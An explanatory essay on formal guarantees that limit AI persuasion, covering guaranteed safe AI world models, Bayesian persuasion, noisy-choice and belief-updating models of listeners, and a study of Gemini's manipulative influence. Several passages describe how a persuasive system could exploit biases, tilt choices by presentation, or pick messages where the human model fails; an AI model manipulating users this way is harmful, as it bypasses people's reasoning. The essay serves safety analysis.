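# Justifying a restricted class of human models in guarantees about AI persuasion

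## What a guarantee about persuasion assumes about people

AI persuasion is a change in people's beliefs or choices caused by what an AI system writes or says to them. Researchers mostly study it in experiments where they ask people for a view, let them talk with a system, and ask again. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such studies, run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. The model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, changed both what participants believed and what they then did.

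An experiment measures how much certain messages persuaded the people tested. A guarantee would also cover untested messages and people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) provides the template for such guarantees. It defines guaranteed safe AI as a family of approaches with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs change the world; a safety specification, which states the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification in that world model. For persuasion, the most important part of the world model is its mathematical description of the listener. Any description definite enough to be useful excludes some conceivable people, and the difficulty is justifying their exclusion.

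### The guarantee as a formula

A human model is a rule that gives, for each message or conversation, the probabilities of what a person will then believe or do. It can be simple ("buys with probability 0.2, whatever the advertisement") or elaborate. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) expresses several human models as equations and has language models act them out in the role of a court hearing evidence from old London trials.

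Write H for the class of human models that a guarantee covers, and M for the set of messages that the system can send. The persuasion effect of a message m on a person who follows the model h is the change in a belief, or in the probability of a choice, compared with no message or a neutral one:

effect(h, m) = | probability of the choice after m − probability of the choice without m |

The guarantee is then:

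for every h in H and every m in M: effect(h, m) ≤ ε

Here ε is the stated bound. With ε = 0.05, no message shifts the probability of the choice by more than five percentage points in anyone who behaves as some model in H does. If the system adapts its messages to facts it learns along the way, m has to stand for the whole policy, the rule that turns facts into messages, and the effect is an average over the facts. Measuring the effect of a single message would be misleading, because one damning report can take a judge from certain acquittal to certain conviction, while the investigation that sometimes produces such a report moves her much less on average.

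The formula covers every element of M and every element of H. A designer can shrink M by engineering, for instance with a filter or a fixed menu of replies. But the choice of H is a claim about people, and choosing a smaller H doesn't make anyone harder to persuade.

### Too many models, or too few

Suppose that H contains every conceivable human model. Then for each message m, H includes a model of a person who does the harmful thing after reading m and at no other time. The effect of m on that person is 1, even if m is "the library closes at six". So every system that speaks fails for every ε below 1, and restricting M does not help, because H still contains such a model for each remaining message. The only guarantees left are vacuous, since they either cover a silent system or set ε = 1, which forbids nothing. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2023) reports a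 related result in economics, found earlier by Babichenko and colleagues, that a persuader who knows nothing about what the listener wants cannot guarantee any nontrivial limit on regret, the shortfall from what full knowledge would have achieved.

Some models must therefore be excluded from H, but any guarantee becomes provable if H is small enough. If H contains only a person who ignores all messages, the effect is zero everywhere and the proof takes one line. A designer could make a subtler version of this mistake by proving a bound only for people who weigh evidence correctly. The proof could be flawless, and the system could still sway many users who do not weigh evidence correctly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines verification as giving justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification, and summarizes it as the question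 "did I build the system right?" A proof can fully satisfy that definition even if H is the wrong set of models.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection to the whole approach in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that a proof relative to a world model moves the problem, since someone must now show that the model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues' answer is that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, but making an assumption explicit helps only if people can say what would count for or against it, and it is far from obvious that they can do this for assumptions about human listeners.

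### Human behaviour inside guaranteed safe AI

The 2024 paper predicts that many world models will have to include people, but it expresses doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. Such a model, it remarks, would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. The paper instead proposes nondeterminism, in the sense of nondeterministic automata in computer science. The world model lists a set or class of possible behaviours for each person. Each behaviour may involve chance, but the model assigns no probabilities to which behaviour is the real one. The verifier then has to check the specification against every member of the class.

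This is the "every h in H" of the formula. The designer doesn't have to know exactly how anyone thinks, but somebody has to decide which behaviours go into the class. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. At the top of the scale there is no world model, only a specification that must hold in all possible worlds. They think this might work for a sensor but say that such rigour is out of reach for social phenomena. The example of the obedient person shows why. They have a more modest practice in mind, which they illustrate with a self-driving car. The car's world model includes models of the humans around it, some learned from data and some written by experts. Monitors check during the drive whether the assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't.

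Later documents have narrower ambitions where people are concerned. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, asks for a guarantee over an infinite family of "plausible" initial conditions of the environment. If the environment contains people, the word "plausible" restricts which models of them the guarantee covers. The thesis's sample specification limits the probability that the system harms someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing, and the persuasion effect uses the same comparison. Dalrymple wants to apply the approach to problems that science already understands substantially and can measure in detail. He sees commercial value in fields where reliability matters, beyond entertainment, media, advertising and sales, of which at least the last two consist largely of persuasion.

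Ammann (2025), a co-author of the 2024 paper, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model needs to be a sound over-approximation: it may be vague but must never be wrong. For example, a model can correctly put the temperature below 50 without giving its exact value. Applied to people, this means that H may contain people who do not exist but must not omit people who do. Yet Ammann considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what individual humans do, where the law of large numbers cannot average out their differences, and does not think it promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain.

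Yet the same post says the approach is meant for, among other things, AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. One reader asked in the comments how anybody would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and another called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". The closest thing to a reply in the post is its device against hidden messages, which applies to M, not H. If the verifier checks that an answer is correct and that no other answer is, the system can only give that answer or decline, so it has at most one bit of influence. This may suit a scheduling problem, but a conversation rarely has a unique correct next sentence.

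The programme's current thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), keeps the comparison with an AI that does nothing. It also makes a point that applies directly to H, which is that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, and humans must audit these. The programme starts with cybersecurity and plans to expand to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices. Its long list of example domains includes robots in human environments and hospital triage, but no conversational systems. The people who shaped this kind of guarantee have therefore mostly avoided the case in which H is hardest to define, and as proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in defining H.

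### The judge

An example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a restriction on H can achieve. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both. Her prior probability of guilt is 0.3. A prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of the truth. He designs the investigation, choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert. By law he must then report the full result honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

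She revises her belief by Bayes' rule. For a report s,

Pr(guilty | s) = Pr(s | guilty) × 0.3 / [ Pr(s | guilty) × 0.3 + Pr(s | innocent) × 0.7 ]

The result is her posterior. The rule is often easier to use with odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the defendant is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent. Her prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7. She convicts when her posterior is at least 0.5, or even odds, assuming ties go to the prosecutor.

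With no investigation, the judge always acquits, so the probability of conviction is 0. If the investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts exactly the guilty, with probability 0.3. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the rest. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get the report "guilty". Half of these 60 are guilty, so the judge's posterior probability of guilt is exactly 0.5 and she convicts. She acquits the other 40, certain that they are innocent. The probability of conviction has risen from 0 to 0.6, although the judge knows that only 30 defendants in 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

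He cannot get beyond 0.6. Average the judge's posterior over all the reports she might see, weighting each report by its probability, and the result must be her prior:

sum over s of Pr(s) × Pr(guilty | s) = Pr(guilty) = 0.3

Let c be the probability of conviction. Her posterior is at least 0.5 when she convicts and at least 0 otherwise, so her average posterior is at least 0.5c. That average must equal her prior of 0.3, so c ≤ 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging condition is the only restriction Bayes' rule places on what a persuader can do to beliefs, so a persuader can reach this bound.

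This argument holds however intelligent the persuader is, provided that the judge's prior matches the facts and she knows how the reports arise. Restricting H is attractive because one assumption about the listener gives a bound on every possible speaker, which no amount of testing speakers could provide.

This bound is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the judge's prior. For a prior p below 0.5, the same steps limit the probability of conviction to 2p. The prosecutor can reach 0.2 when the prior is 0.1 and 0.9 when it is 0.45, and the limit approaches 1 as the prior approaches 0.5. A class H that includes every perfectly rational judge, whatever her prior, therefore has no useful bound. Besides requiring correct reasoning, the designer must make assumptions about what people believe and want before they interact with the system. The choice of which quantity to bound also matters.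 The judge's average belief does not change, so a guarantee about average belief would hold with ε = 0 even if convictions rose from none to sixty in a hundred. These results also assume that the judge makes no mistakes. If her choices are noisy, like those of the listener whom Feng and colleagues study, or if she misweighs evidence, the figure of 0.6 no longer follows.

The example also shows that limiting effect is not the same as limiting manipulation. The investigation that reveals the whole truth has an effect of 0.3, so a guarantee with ε = 0.1 would forbid it and keep the judge from learning who is guilty. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as influence by relevant facts and sound reasons that leaves people free to deliberate. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or degrades people's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting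 information. Their outcome measure covers both, which is why they call it persuasive efficacy. They also found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it influenced people, so neither measure can replace the other. A low bound on effect can therefore be too strict about honest evidence and still allow a small deception. The prosecutor's own investigation is hard to classify under either definition, because every report accurately gives the result of a procedure the judge understands, yet half of those she convicts are innocent.

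The result also depends on the baseline. The study's control group read information cards that favoured one option, and the model also argued for one side. The measured difference is therefore what conversation with the model adds to slanted reading material, which may differ from its effect compared with no material at all.

### The exclusion argument

To leave a human model h out of H based on evidence, a designer has to reason roughly as follows.

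Content: the class H rules something out, so that some possible observation would contradict the claim that users behave as its models do.

People: the people tested represent the people who will use the system.

Messages: the messages tested cover what the system can send.

Stability: people will go on responding as they did in the tests.

Conclusion: if nobody in the tests behaved as h does, the designer may leave h out.

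Each premise can fail while the others hold. The content premise fails for a class that fits any behavior, such as "people do whatever seems best to them at the moment". The people premise is doubtful whenever the sample is narrow. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between their three countries and warn that results from one region may not carry over to another. The messages premise is also doubtful in their study, because conversations with a minimum of five exchanges provide little evidence about a companion that somebody talks to every evening for a year.

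Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the problem of stability with self-driving cars. If a car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles under the same conditions. But human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and then the figure may no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues add that using powerful AI itself tends to create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that conditions will shift. People who talk to persuasive AI for years may become warier or more trusting, and either change would make them different from the people in the experiment.

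The conclusion requires all four premises. If each were 90 per cent likely to be true and they were independent, the chance that all four hold would be about 66 per cent, which is low for a guarantee.

Including a human model takes much less evidence than excluding one. If researchers properly observe one person following a machine's instruction against her own interest, they have shown that such people exist, even if she is not typical or will have changed by next year. Excluding the model requires a universal negative, that no user will ever behave this way under any message in M. Dalrymple notes the same asymmetry in ordinary safety tests, where finding a problem proves that there is one, while finding none is very little evidence about prompts outside the test set. So the sensible default is to keep a model in. But applying this default without exception brings back the obedient person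 and makes the guarantee vacuous. Every useful guarantee about persuasion therefore rests on some universal negative, and how far tests can support one is a separate question. Developers often exclude models by oversight, without arguing for the exclusion. Cheng and colleagues observe that the simulated humans that developers use in safety evaluations often fail to cover the breadth of human behaviour.

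### Four grounds for leaving someone out

"We left that model out" can mean four different things, and they call for different support.

The strongest justification for excluding a model of a person is that nobody is like that. This is surely true of a person who obeys any sentence, since they would have to obey every advertisement they read. But excluding only that model barely improves the guarantee, because similar models remain. Someone who resists advertisements, strangers and relatives, yet does what one trusted assistant suggests late at night, is not so obviously unrealistic. To get a useful bound, the designer must exclude these similar models too, and common sense soon becomes insufficient to justify doing so.

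A weaker justification for excluding such people is that they are rare. This may be easier to support, but it changes what is guaranteed. If a fraction δ of users falls outside H, the average effect over all users is at most (1 − δ)ε + δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.0595, only slightly above ε. But there is no bound for any single user in the remaining one per cent, which would be a million people in a service with a hundred million users. Rarity is also hard to establish at this scale. If a random sample of 10,101 people contained no such people, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on their share would be about 0.03 per cent, or 30,000 people in the same service.

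A designer may also argue that such people will not use the system. This is the only ground that engineering can make more likely to hold, through age checks or by selling the tool only to professionals, much as the maker of a self-driving car limits the roads where it can drive itself. The claim fails when someone else takes over an account, or when a user passes the system's words on to someone who never signed up.

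Lastly, a designer may accept that such people exist and will use the system, but deny being answerable for them because, say, they ignored a clear warning or asked to be talked into something. Experiments can measure how many such people there are and how far they move, but not who should bear the loss. That is a value judgement, and designers are not the obvious people to make it alone. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. Part of the question is already settled by law. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit vulnerabilities when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Where the article applies, a designer can hardly disclaim people because they were easy to exploit. In practice, this last ground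 is seldom stated openly. It tends to be presented as a fact, "no reasonable person would believe that", which excludes the people who would believe it by treating them as unreasonable.

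## Models of noisy but rational choice

Unlike real people, the judge in the courtroom example never makes a mistake. An obvious fix is to add people to H who usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers often describe such people with the logit, or Boltzmann, rule, so it is a natural first candidate for a class of human models. Whether it can support a guarantee depends on which people it leaves out and on whether real people behave as it predicts.

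### The logit formula

Suppose a person chooses among options whose values to her are u(1), u(2) and so on. The logit rule gives the probability that she chooses option a:

Pr(a) = exp(λ u(a)) / [ sum over all options b of exp(λ u(b)) ]

The rationality parameter λ is zero or positive. At λ = 0 she picks at random, and as λ grows, the probability that she picks the best option approaches 1. At values in between, she makes large mistakes less often than small ones, because the odds of choosing a over b are exp(λ(u(a) − u(b))). With λ = 5, an advantage of 0.4 gives odds of about 7.4 to 1, and an advantage of 0.04 gives odds of about 1.2 to 1. The size of λ depends on the units of value, so it is not purely a trait of the person. Someone with λ = 5 when values are in dollars has λ = 0.05 when they are in cents.

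The idea goes back to experiments on perception. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) describes the typical task, in which people judge which of two lights is brighter. They seldom err when the difference is large and do little better than guess when it is tiny. A simple explanation is that each light's perceived brightness is its real brightness plus a random shock, and people report whichever light seems brighter. If the shocks are independent and all follow the same extreme-value distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are given exactly by the logit formula. In 1995 the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended this idea to game theory with quantal response equilibrium, in which every player chooses noisily and correctly anticipates how noisily the others choose. "Quantal" means that the options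 are separate. The version for a single decision maker, such as the judge, is called quantal response.

### A judge who makes mistakes

Let a correct verdict be worth 1 to the judge and a wrong one 0. If her belief in guilt is μ, then convicting is worth μ and acquitting is worth 1 − μ, and the logit rule becomes:

Pr(convict) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2μ − 1)))

She still starts with a prior of 0.3 and revises it by Bayes' rule. With λ = 5 and no investigation, she convicts with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 0.119.

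The prosecutor's best investigation can be found by plotting the judge's probability of convicting against her belief that the defendant is guilty, which gives an S-shaped curve. An investigation splits the judge's belief of 0.3 into several possible beliefs that average 0.3. If there are two, the overall probability of conviction is the height, at 0.3, of the straight line joining their points on the curve. The prosecutor wants the highest such line, which starts at belief 0 and is tangent to the upper part of the curve. Feng and colleagues also use a tangent construction for the general problem. For λ = 5, the line rises from a height of 0.007 at belief 0 to 0.853 at belief 0.676. Its slope is therefore 1.252, and its height at 0.3 is 0.007 + 0.3 × 1.252, or 0.382.

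The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| λ | Conviction probability without an investigation | With the best investigation | Persuasion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.310 | 0.364 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.382 | 0.263 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.444 | 0.426 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| growing without limit | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The last row is the bound for a judge who makes no mistakes. The effect is smaller for a less rational judge, because she responds less to all evidence, including honest evidence. The prosecutor also has to be more honest with her. At a belief of 0.5 she convicts only half the time, so he must convince her more firmly. With λ = 5, his best investigation reports "guilty" for the 30 guilty defendants in 100 and for only about 14 innocent ones, compared with 30 innocent ones when the judge makes no mistakes. Feng and colleagues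 prove that whenever the sender cares only about what the receiver does, the best scheme reveals more to a less rational receiver.

A designer could truthfully advertise a guarantee that covers people with any level of error, from perfect reasoners to people who choose at random. In this example the wider coverage adds no protection, because nobody it includes is easier to persuade than a perfect reasoner. This result depends on the prior, and noise can make people slightly easier to push towards a choice they already favour. If the judge's prior is 0.6, a perfectly rational judge convicts anyway and the prosecutor has nothing to gain, while a judge with λ = 5 convicts with probability 0.731, which the best investigation raises to 0.758.

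In the formula, a message can change the verdict only by changing μ. The shocks favour neither verdict and do not depend on the message. The class therefore leaves out everyone whose errors lean in a direction that a message can choose. Suppose that flattery, urgency or a highlighted button adds a tilt t to the apparent value of convicting, without changing what the judge believes:

Pr(convict) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2μ − 1 + t)))

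At a belief of 0.3, a tilt of 0.6 makes her convict with probability 0.73 if λ = 5 and 0.98 if λ = 20. Bayes' rule places no limit on t, so the bound of 0.6 no longer holds. A high λ makes matters worse here because she responds precisely to a distorted comparison.

Tilted errors are easy to find. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, had 100 participants in Vienna each play 200 rounds of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Participants chose the option at the top of the screen too often, as if it were worth about three euros more, roughly 6 per cent of the largest reward. If the same tilt carried over to the judge with λ = 5, it would raise her conviction probability from 0.119 to 0.154 without any evidence. The effect is small, but it came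 from an ordinary screen layout that nobody had designed to persuade. Since including a human model requires far less evidence than excluding one, this is already a good reason to include people with tilted errors in H. The experiment did not test how large a tilt a deliberate design could produce.

### A persuader who does not know λ

Feng and colleagues prove that keeping a system from knowing how rational a user is offers little protection against persuasion when the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, as the prosecutor's does. A scheme that is optimal for a perfectly rational receiver and reveals the cases it does not pool achieves at least half of the best possible payoff at every λ.

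The courtroom example shows where the half comes from. The prosecutor's original investigation leaves the judge's belief at exactly 0.5 for 60 defendants in 100. A noisy judge convicts half of these, whatever her λ, and almost none of the other 40. With λ = 5, the conviction rate is 0.303, against a best possible rate of 0.382. As λ grows, the conviction rate falls towards 0.3 while the best possible rate rises towards 0.6. The prosecutor therefore loses most from his ignorance when the judge is almost perfectly rational, and even then he gets half the best possible rate.

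The result changes if the sender's payoff also depends on the facts, as with a video platform that earns more from some videos than from others. Some problems then have no single scheme that achieves any fixed fraction of the best payoff across all values of λ. The proof uses two equally likely states. The receiver's payoff from acting is −1 in the first state and −2 in the second, and the sender gains only if the receiver acts in the second. The best scheme for one λ then does very badly at another.

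This helps a guarantee less than it seems to, because the theorem is about ratios of payoffs, while the bound ε is an absolute number. In the example, the receiver acts with probability at most 1/(1 + exp(λ)) whatever the sender says, which is below 1 per cent at λ = 5, so a sender who misses most of the best payoff loses very little. Knowing λ also helps the sender. Feng and colleagues show that, for problems with two states and a large enough λ, a sender who knows λ to within a factor K can find a scheme whose shortfall grows only in proportion to K. Their receiver always follows the logit rule, so none of these results covers a message that biases her errors.

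### Free noise fits any behaviour

Few people would insist that human error follows a logit model exactly, so a cautious designer might allow the noise to have any distribution with mean zero, so that it favours no option on average. This class of models seems broad but still seems to require some rationality.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, for any finite game and any pattern of behaviour in which every option has some chance, there are noise distributions with mean zero that make the pattern a quantal response equilibrium. The theorem still holds if the noise must be independent across options, or if it must have the same distribution for every option. Requiring both rules out some patterns.

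Goeree and colleagues' version of the proof takes a few lines when there are two options. Suppose the options are worth 1 and 2, and we want to model a person who picks the worse one 99 times in 100.

- Add no noise to the better option, so that its perceived value is always 2.
- With probability 0.99, add 2 to the worse option. Its perceived value is then 3, and she picks it.
- With probability 0.01, subtract 198 from the worse option. Its perceived value is then −197, and she picks the better one.
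- The average noise on the worse option is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 198, which is zero.

For any other probability p, 198 becomes 2p/(1 − p). Requiring the errors to average zero has no effect, because a rare and enormous error in one direction balances a small and nearly constant error in the other.

Giving both options the same noise distribution doesn't help either. For example, the better option's noise could be drawn uniformly from −100 to 100, and the worse option's noise could be that number plus 2, wrapping around to −100 if the sum passes 100. Both noises then have the same distribution, but the worse option's noise is 2 higher 99% of the time.

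In persuasion, each message puts the listener in a new situation. If the noise may differ from message to message, H again includes someone almost exactly like the obedient person, so the guarantee is vacuous and the content premise of the exclusion argument fails.

Haile and colleagues' theorem shows that any empirical content in quantal response must come from further assumptions about the noise. They do not regard this as a criticism of quantal response, and they propose several such assumptions. The most useful is invariance, which says that the distribution of the noise stays the same when the payoffs change. The counterpart for persuasion is that the distribution stays the same when the message changes. This assumption gives the class its content, but a designer has the least reason to trust it, because someone who wants to manipulate a listener will look for messages that violate it.

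### What fixed noise forbids

Logit noise that is independent and identical across options rules out many patterns of choice, at least with three or more options. Suppose the options are worth 1, 2 and 3. Each step of one unit multiplies the odds by the same factor, so if a person picks the best option twice as often as the middle one, she must pick the middle one twice as often as the worst. The probabilities are then 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A worse option also can't be chosen more often than a better one, and adding a new option can't change the odds between two old ones, a property that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Shops sometimes place a poor product next to a good one to make the good one look better. If this changes a customer's odds of choosing the good product over a third one, even though she values both the same as before, she is outside the class.

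With only two options, the formula rules out much less, because any probability above one half for the better option fits some λ. If we observe the judge only at a belief of 0.3 and she convicts with probability 0.119, we can infer that λ = 5, but we haven't tested the formula. To test it, we need to observe her at a second belief. At 0.676, for example, λ = 5 predicts a conviction probability of 0.853. Haile and colleagues point out that many experimental papers estimate a new λ for each set of payoffs, which makes this kind of test impossible. They also cite studies in which one fixed noise distribution predicted behaviour poorly across different games.

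Goeree and colleagues drop the formula and keep four axioms: every option has some chance of being chosen, choice probabilities change smoothly with values, raising an option's value raises its probability, and people choose better options more often than worse ones. In some games, these axioms still exclude most conceivable behaviour, including five sixths of the possible outcomes in one version of matching pennies.

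The last axiom always holds when the noise affects all options alike, but it can fail when the noise is unequal. Suppose the options are again worth 1, 2 and 3, and the noise is normal, with a variance of 10 on the worst option and 0.01 on the other two. A person then picks the worst option about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never, because only the worst one ever seems much better than it is. A seller might create this kind of noise by making a bad product hard to assess. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiments they had in mind were not designed to make people do so.

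### Testing the class on real people

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, devised a test that leaves the shape of the noise free but holds it fixed across games. A person plays several games with the same options and different payoffs. Arrange some of the games in a cycle that ends where it began. If she follows any quantal response model with fixed noise, her choices must satisfy cyclic monotonicity:

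sum over steps in the cycle and over options of [ (value of the option in the next game − its value in this game) × its probability in this game ] ≤ 0

Over a full cycle, each option's rises and falls in value cancel out. But someone whose choices follow the values tends to give an option a low probability just before its value rises and a high one just before it falls. The falls therefore get more weight than the rises, and the total cannot be positive. A positive total means that somewhere in the cycle her choices moved against the values. With two options, the condition is only that she must not choose an option less often when its advantage grows.

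They applied the test to 96 students at the University of California, Irvine, who played card games with three options. With all the data pooled, the test statistic was 68.2, far above the critical value of 30.0, so the students' choices did not fit a single quantal response model. When each student was tested separately, 29 of the 96 failed at the 5 per cent level, compared with about five expected by chance. These results assume that each student expected opponents to play as the student did in the opposite role. When the researchers used the opponents' actual play instead, and tested the two roles separately, 7 students failed in one role and 16 in the other.

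Passing such a test is weak evidence, because each student made only about 40 choices, while the simulations that showed the test could catch violators used at least 1,000. Failing is not conclusive either, because the test also relies on the assumptions that the students did not mind risk, that the noise in their choices stayed the same across games and that they all played the same equilibrium. Melo and colleagues repeated the analysis with various degrees of risk aversion and the results barely changed, but the analysis still relied on the other two assumptions.

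The Vienna experiment gives clearer evidence, with 200 choices per person and a method that can also leave the value of money unspecified. When Hoelzemann and colleagues assumed logit noise and took people to value money in proportion to its amount, they rejected quantal response for 70 per cent of participants. Relaxing either assumption lowered this to about half, and relaxing both lowered it to 30 per cent. Some of those rejections are probably mistaken, since in simulations of the same size the test rejected between 8 and 13 per cent of players who did follow the model. The estimated errors also had the wrong distribution for logit, with too many very small and very large ones and too few in between.

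So the logit class looks false for most of the people tested, while a much looser class may describe most of them but not all. If a fifth of users fall outside H and ε is 0.05, the average persuasion effect over all users is only known to be below 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2, or 0.24. This bound is pessimistic because someone who plays matching pennies oddly need not be easy to persuade. But a designer who wants to leave such people out needs evidence about how they respond to persuasion, and neither experiment provides it, since both changed the payoffs and checked whether choices followed. An experiment that tested the assumption that matters for persuasion would keep the payoffs and relevant facts fixed, change only the wording or presentation, and measure whether the errors shift.

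### What happened in reward learning

AI researchers have used the Boltzmann model for years in reward learning, where a system infers what a person wants from what she does. They usually assume that she takes better actions more often. If that assumption is wrong, the system infers her values incorrectly, and several researchers have studied how large the errors are.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with systematic biases such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance. They used simulations because a learner's conclusions can't be checked against a real person's true values. When the learner treated the simulated people as noisy-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. One simulated person could plan only a few steps ahead, so she walked to a small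 reward nearby instead of a larger one beyond her planning range. The learner inferred that she valued the small reward nearly as much as the large one. The parameter λ represents how often people err but not in which direction, so the learner treated a consistent error as a preference.

Smaller mistakes in the human model did less harm. The learner often did better than with the Boltzmann model when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It could also do better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. Biased people were sometimes more informative than rational ones, provided that the learner modelled them correctly. In a driving simulation, the learner could infer the goals of short-sighted drivers from their behaviour, but it learned almost nothing about the goals of drivers who planned far ahead, because they behaved in much the same way whatever they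 wanted. These were mostly small artificial problems, so the size of the effects may not carry over to real people.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred values. For any problem with a continuous range of actions and any set of observations, they construct a person who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every situation, but whose values the learner gets badly wrong. This person deviates from the model exactly on the actions that the learner happened to observe.

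Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result under an extra condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the condition requires that if raising a goal's value makes a person take some action less often, raising it further cannot reverse this. The expected squared error in the inferred values is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. However, they give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, even though it seems natural.

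Even where the condition holds, the bound can be too loose to be useful. For short-sightedness, they bound the divergence by a constant times the gap between the person's real discount factor (the weight given to a reward one step later) and the assumed one. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a real factor of 0.98 and an assumed factor of 0.99, the bound is 400, which rules out practically nothing for a choice among four actions. The experiments were more encouraging. Ten people played a spacecraft-landing game, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards a model trained on these people's play, the error in the inferred landing site fell, and no small modelling error made the inference disastrously wrong.

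The two papers are compatible, since a bound proportional to the modelling error still allows a large bias to do a lot of damage. The reassuring theorem is hard to use in a guarantee about persuasion because it weights each situation by how often the person meets it, while a guarantee has to hold for every message in M. A human model can be accurate for nearly everything people normally read and badly wrong about a few unusual messages. Hong and colleagues consider their worst case unlikely in practice because the errors would have to occur exactly where they do the most damage. That is reasonable when the system only observes the person, but a persuasive system chooses what to say and may well settle on the messages that the model gets wrong.

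## Models of how people update beliefs

The noisy judge updates her belief correctly and errs only in turning it into a verdict. Real people also misread evidence, so the 0.6 ceiling on convictions may not hold for them. Economists and psychologists have proposed several other updating rules and measured how far people depart from Bayes' rule. A designer might hope to build H from those rules and use those measurements to set its limits.

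### Three alternatives to Bayes' rule

The economist David Grether introduced the most common alternative in 1980. The Grether model keeps the odds form of Bayes' rule and adds two exponents:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α

With both exponents at 1, this is Bayes' rule. A person with β below 1 draws too little from the evidence (under-inference), and a person with β above 1 draws too much (over-inference). A person with α below 1 gives too little weight to her prior, which is called base-rate neglect. The prosecutor's original report of "guilty" has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which raises a Bayesian judge's odds of guilt from 3:7 to even, a belief of 0.5. A judge with α = 0.5 and β = 1 ends at a belief of 0.60 instead, because she gives too little weight to the fact that most defendants are innocent.

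Affine distortion mixes the correct answer with a fixed reference belief:

posterior = χ × reference belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian posterior

Under this rule, beliefs are pulled towards a reference belief whatever the evidence, with a weight χ between 0 and 1. If the reference belief is the prior, the person updates in the right direction but not far enough. If it is certainty in whatever she already thought more likely, she has a form of confirmation bias. In the courtroom example, a judge with χ = 0.2 whose reference belief is her prior of 0.3 convicts at most 55 per cent of the time. If her reference belief is certainty of guilt, she convicts at most 80 per cent of the time, and once χ reaches 2/7 she convicts everybody even if the report is empty.

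Motivated updating treats the belief as something the person chooses, trading accuracy against comfort:

posterior = the belief μ that maximizes U(μ, Bayesian posterior, reference belief)

The utility U falls as μ moves away from either the Bayesian posterior or the reference belief. If both costs grow with the square of the distance, the result is again an affine distortion. If the cost of moving away from the reference belief is instead k times the distance, the person ignores news that should move her by less than k/2, and moves k/2 less than she should in response to larger news. The rule can therefore describe people who give small and large pieces of news different weights. But it restricts behaviour only once U is specified. If U may take any form, it can peak at any belief, so the class fits every behaviour, just as unrestricted noise does.

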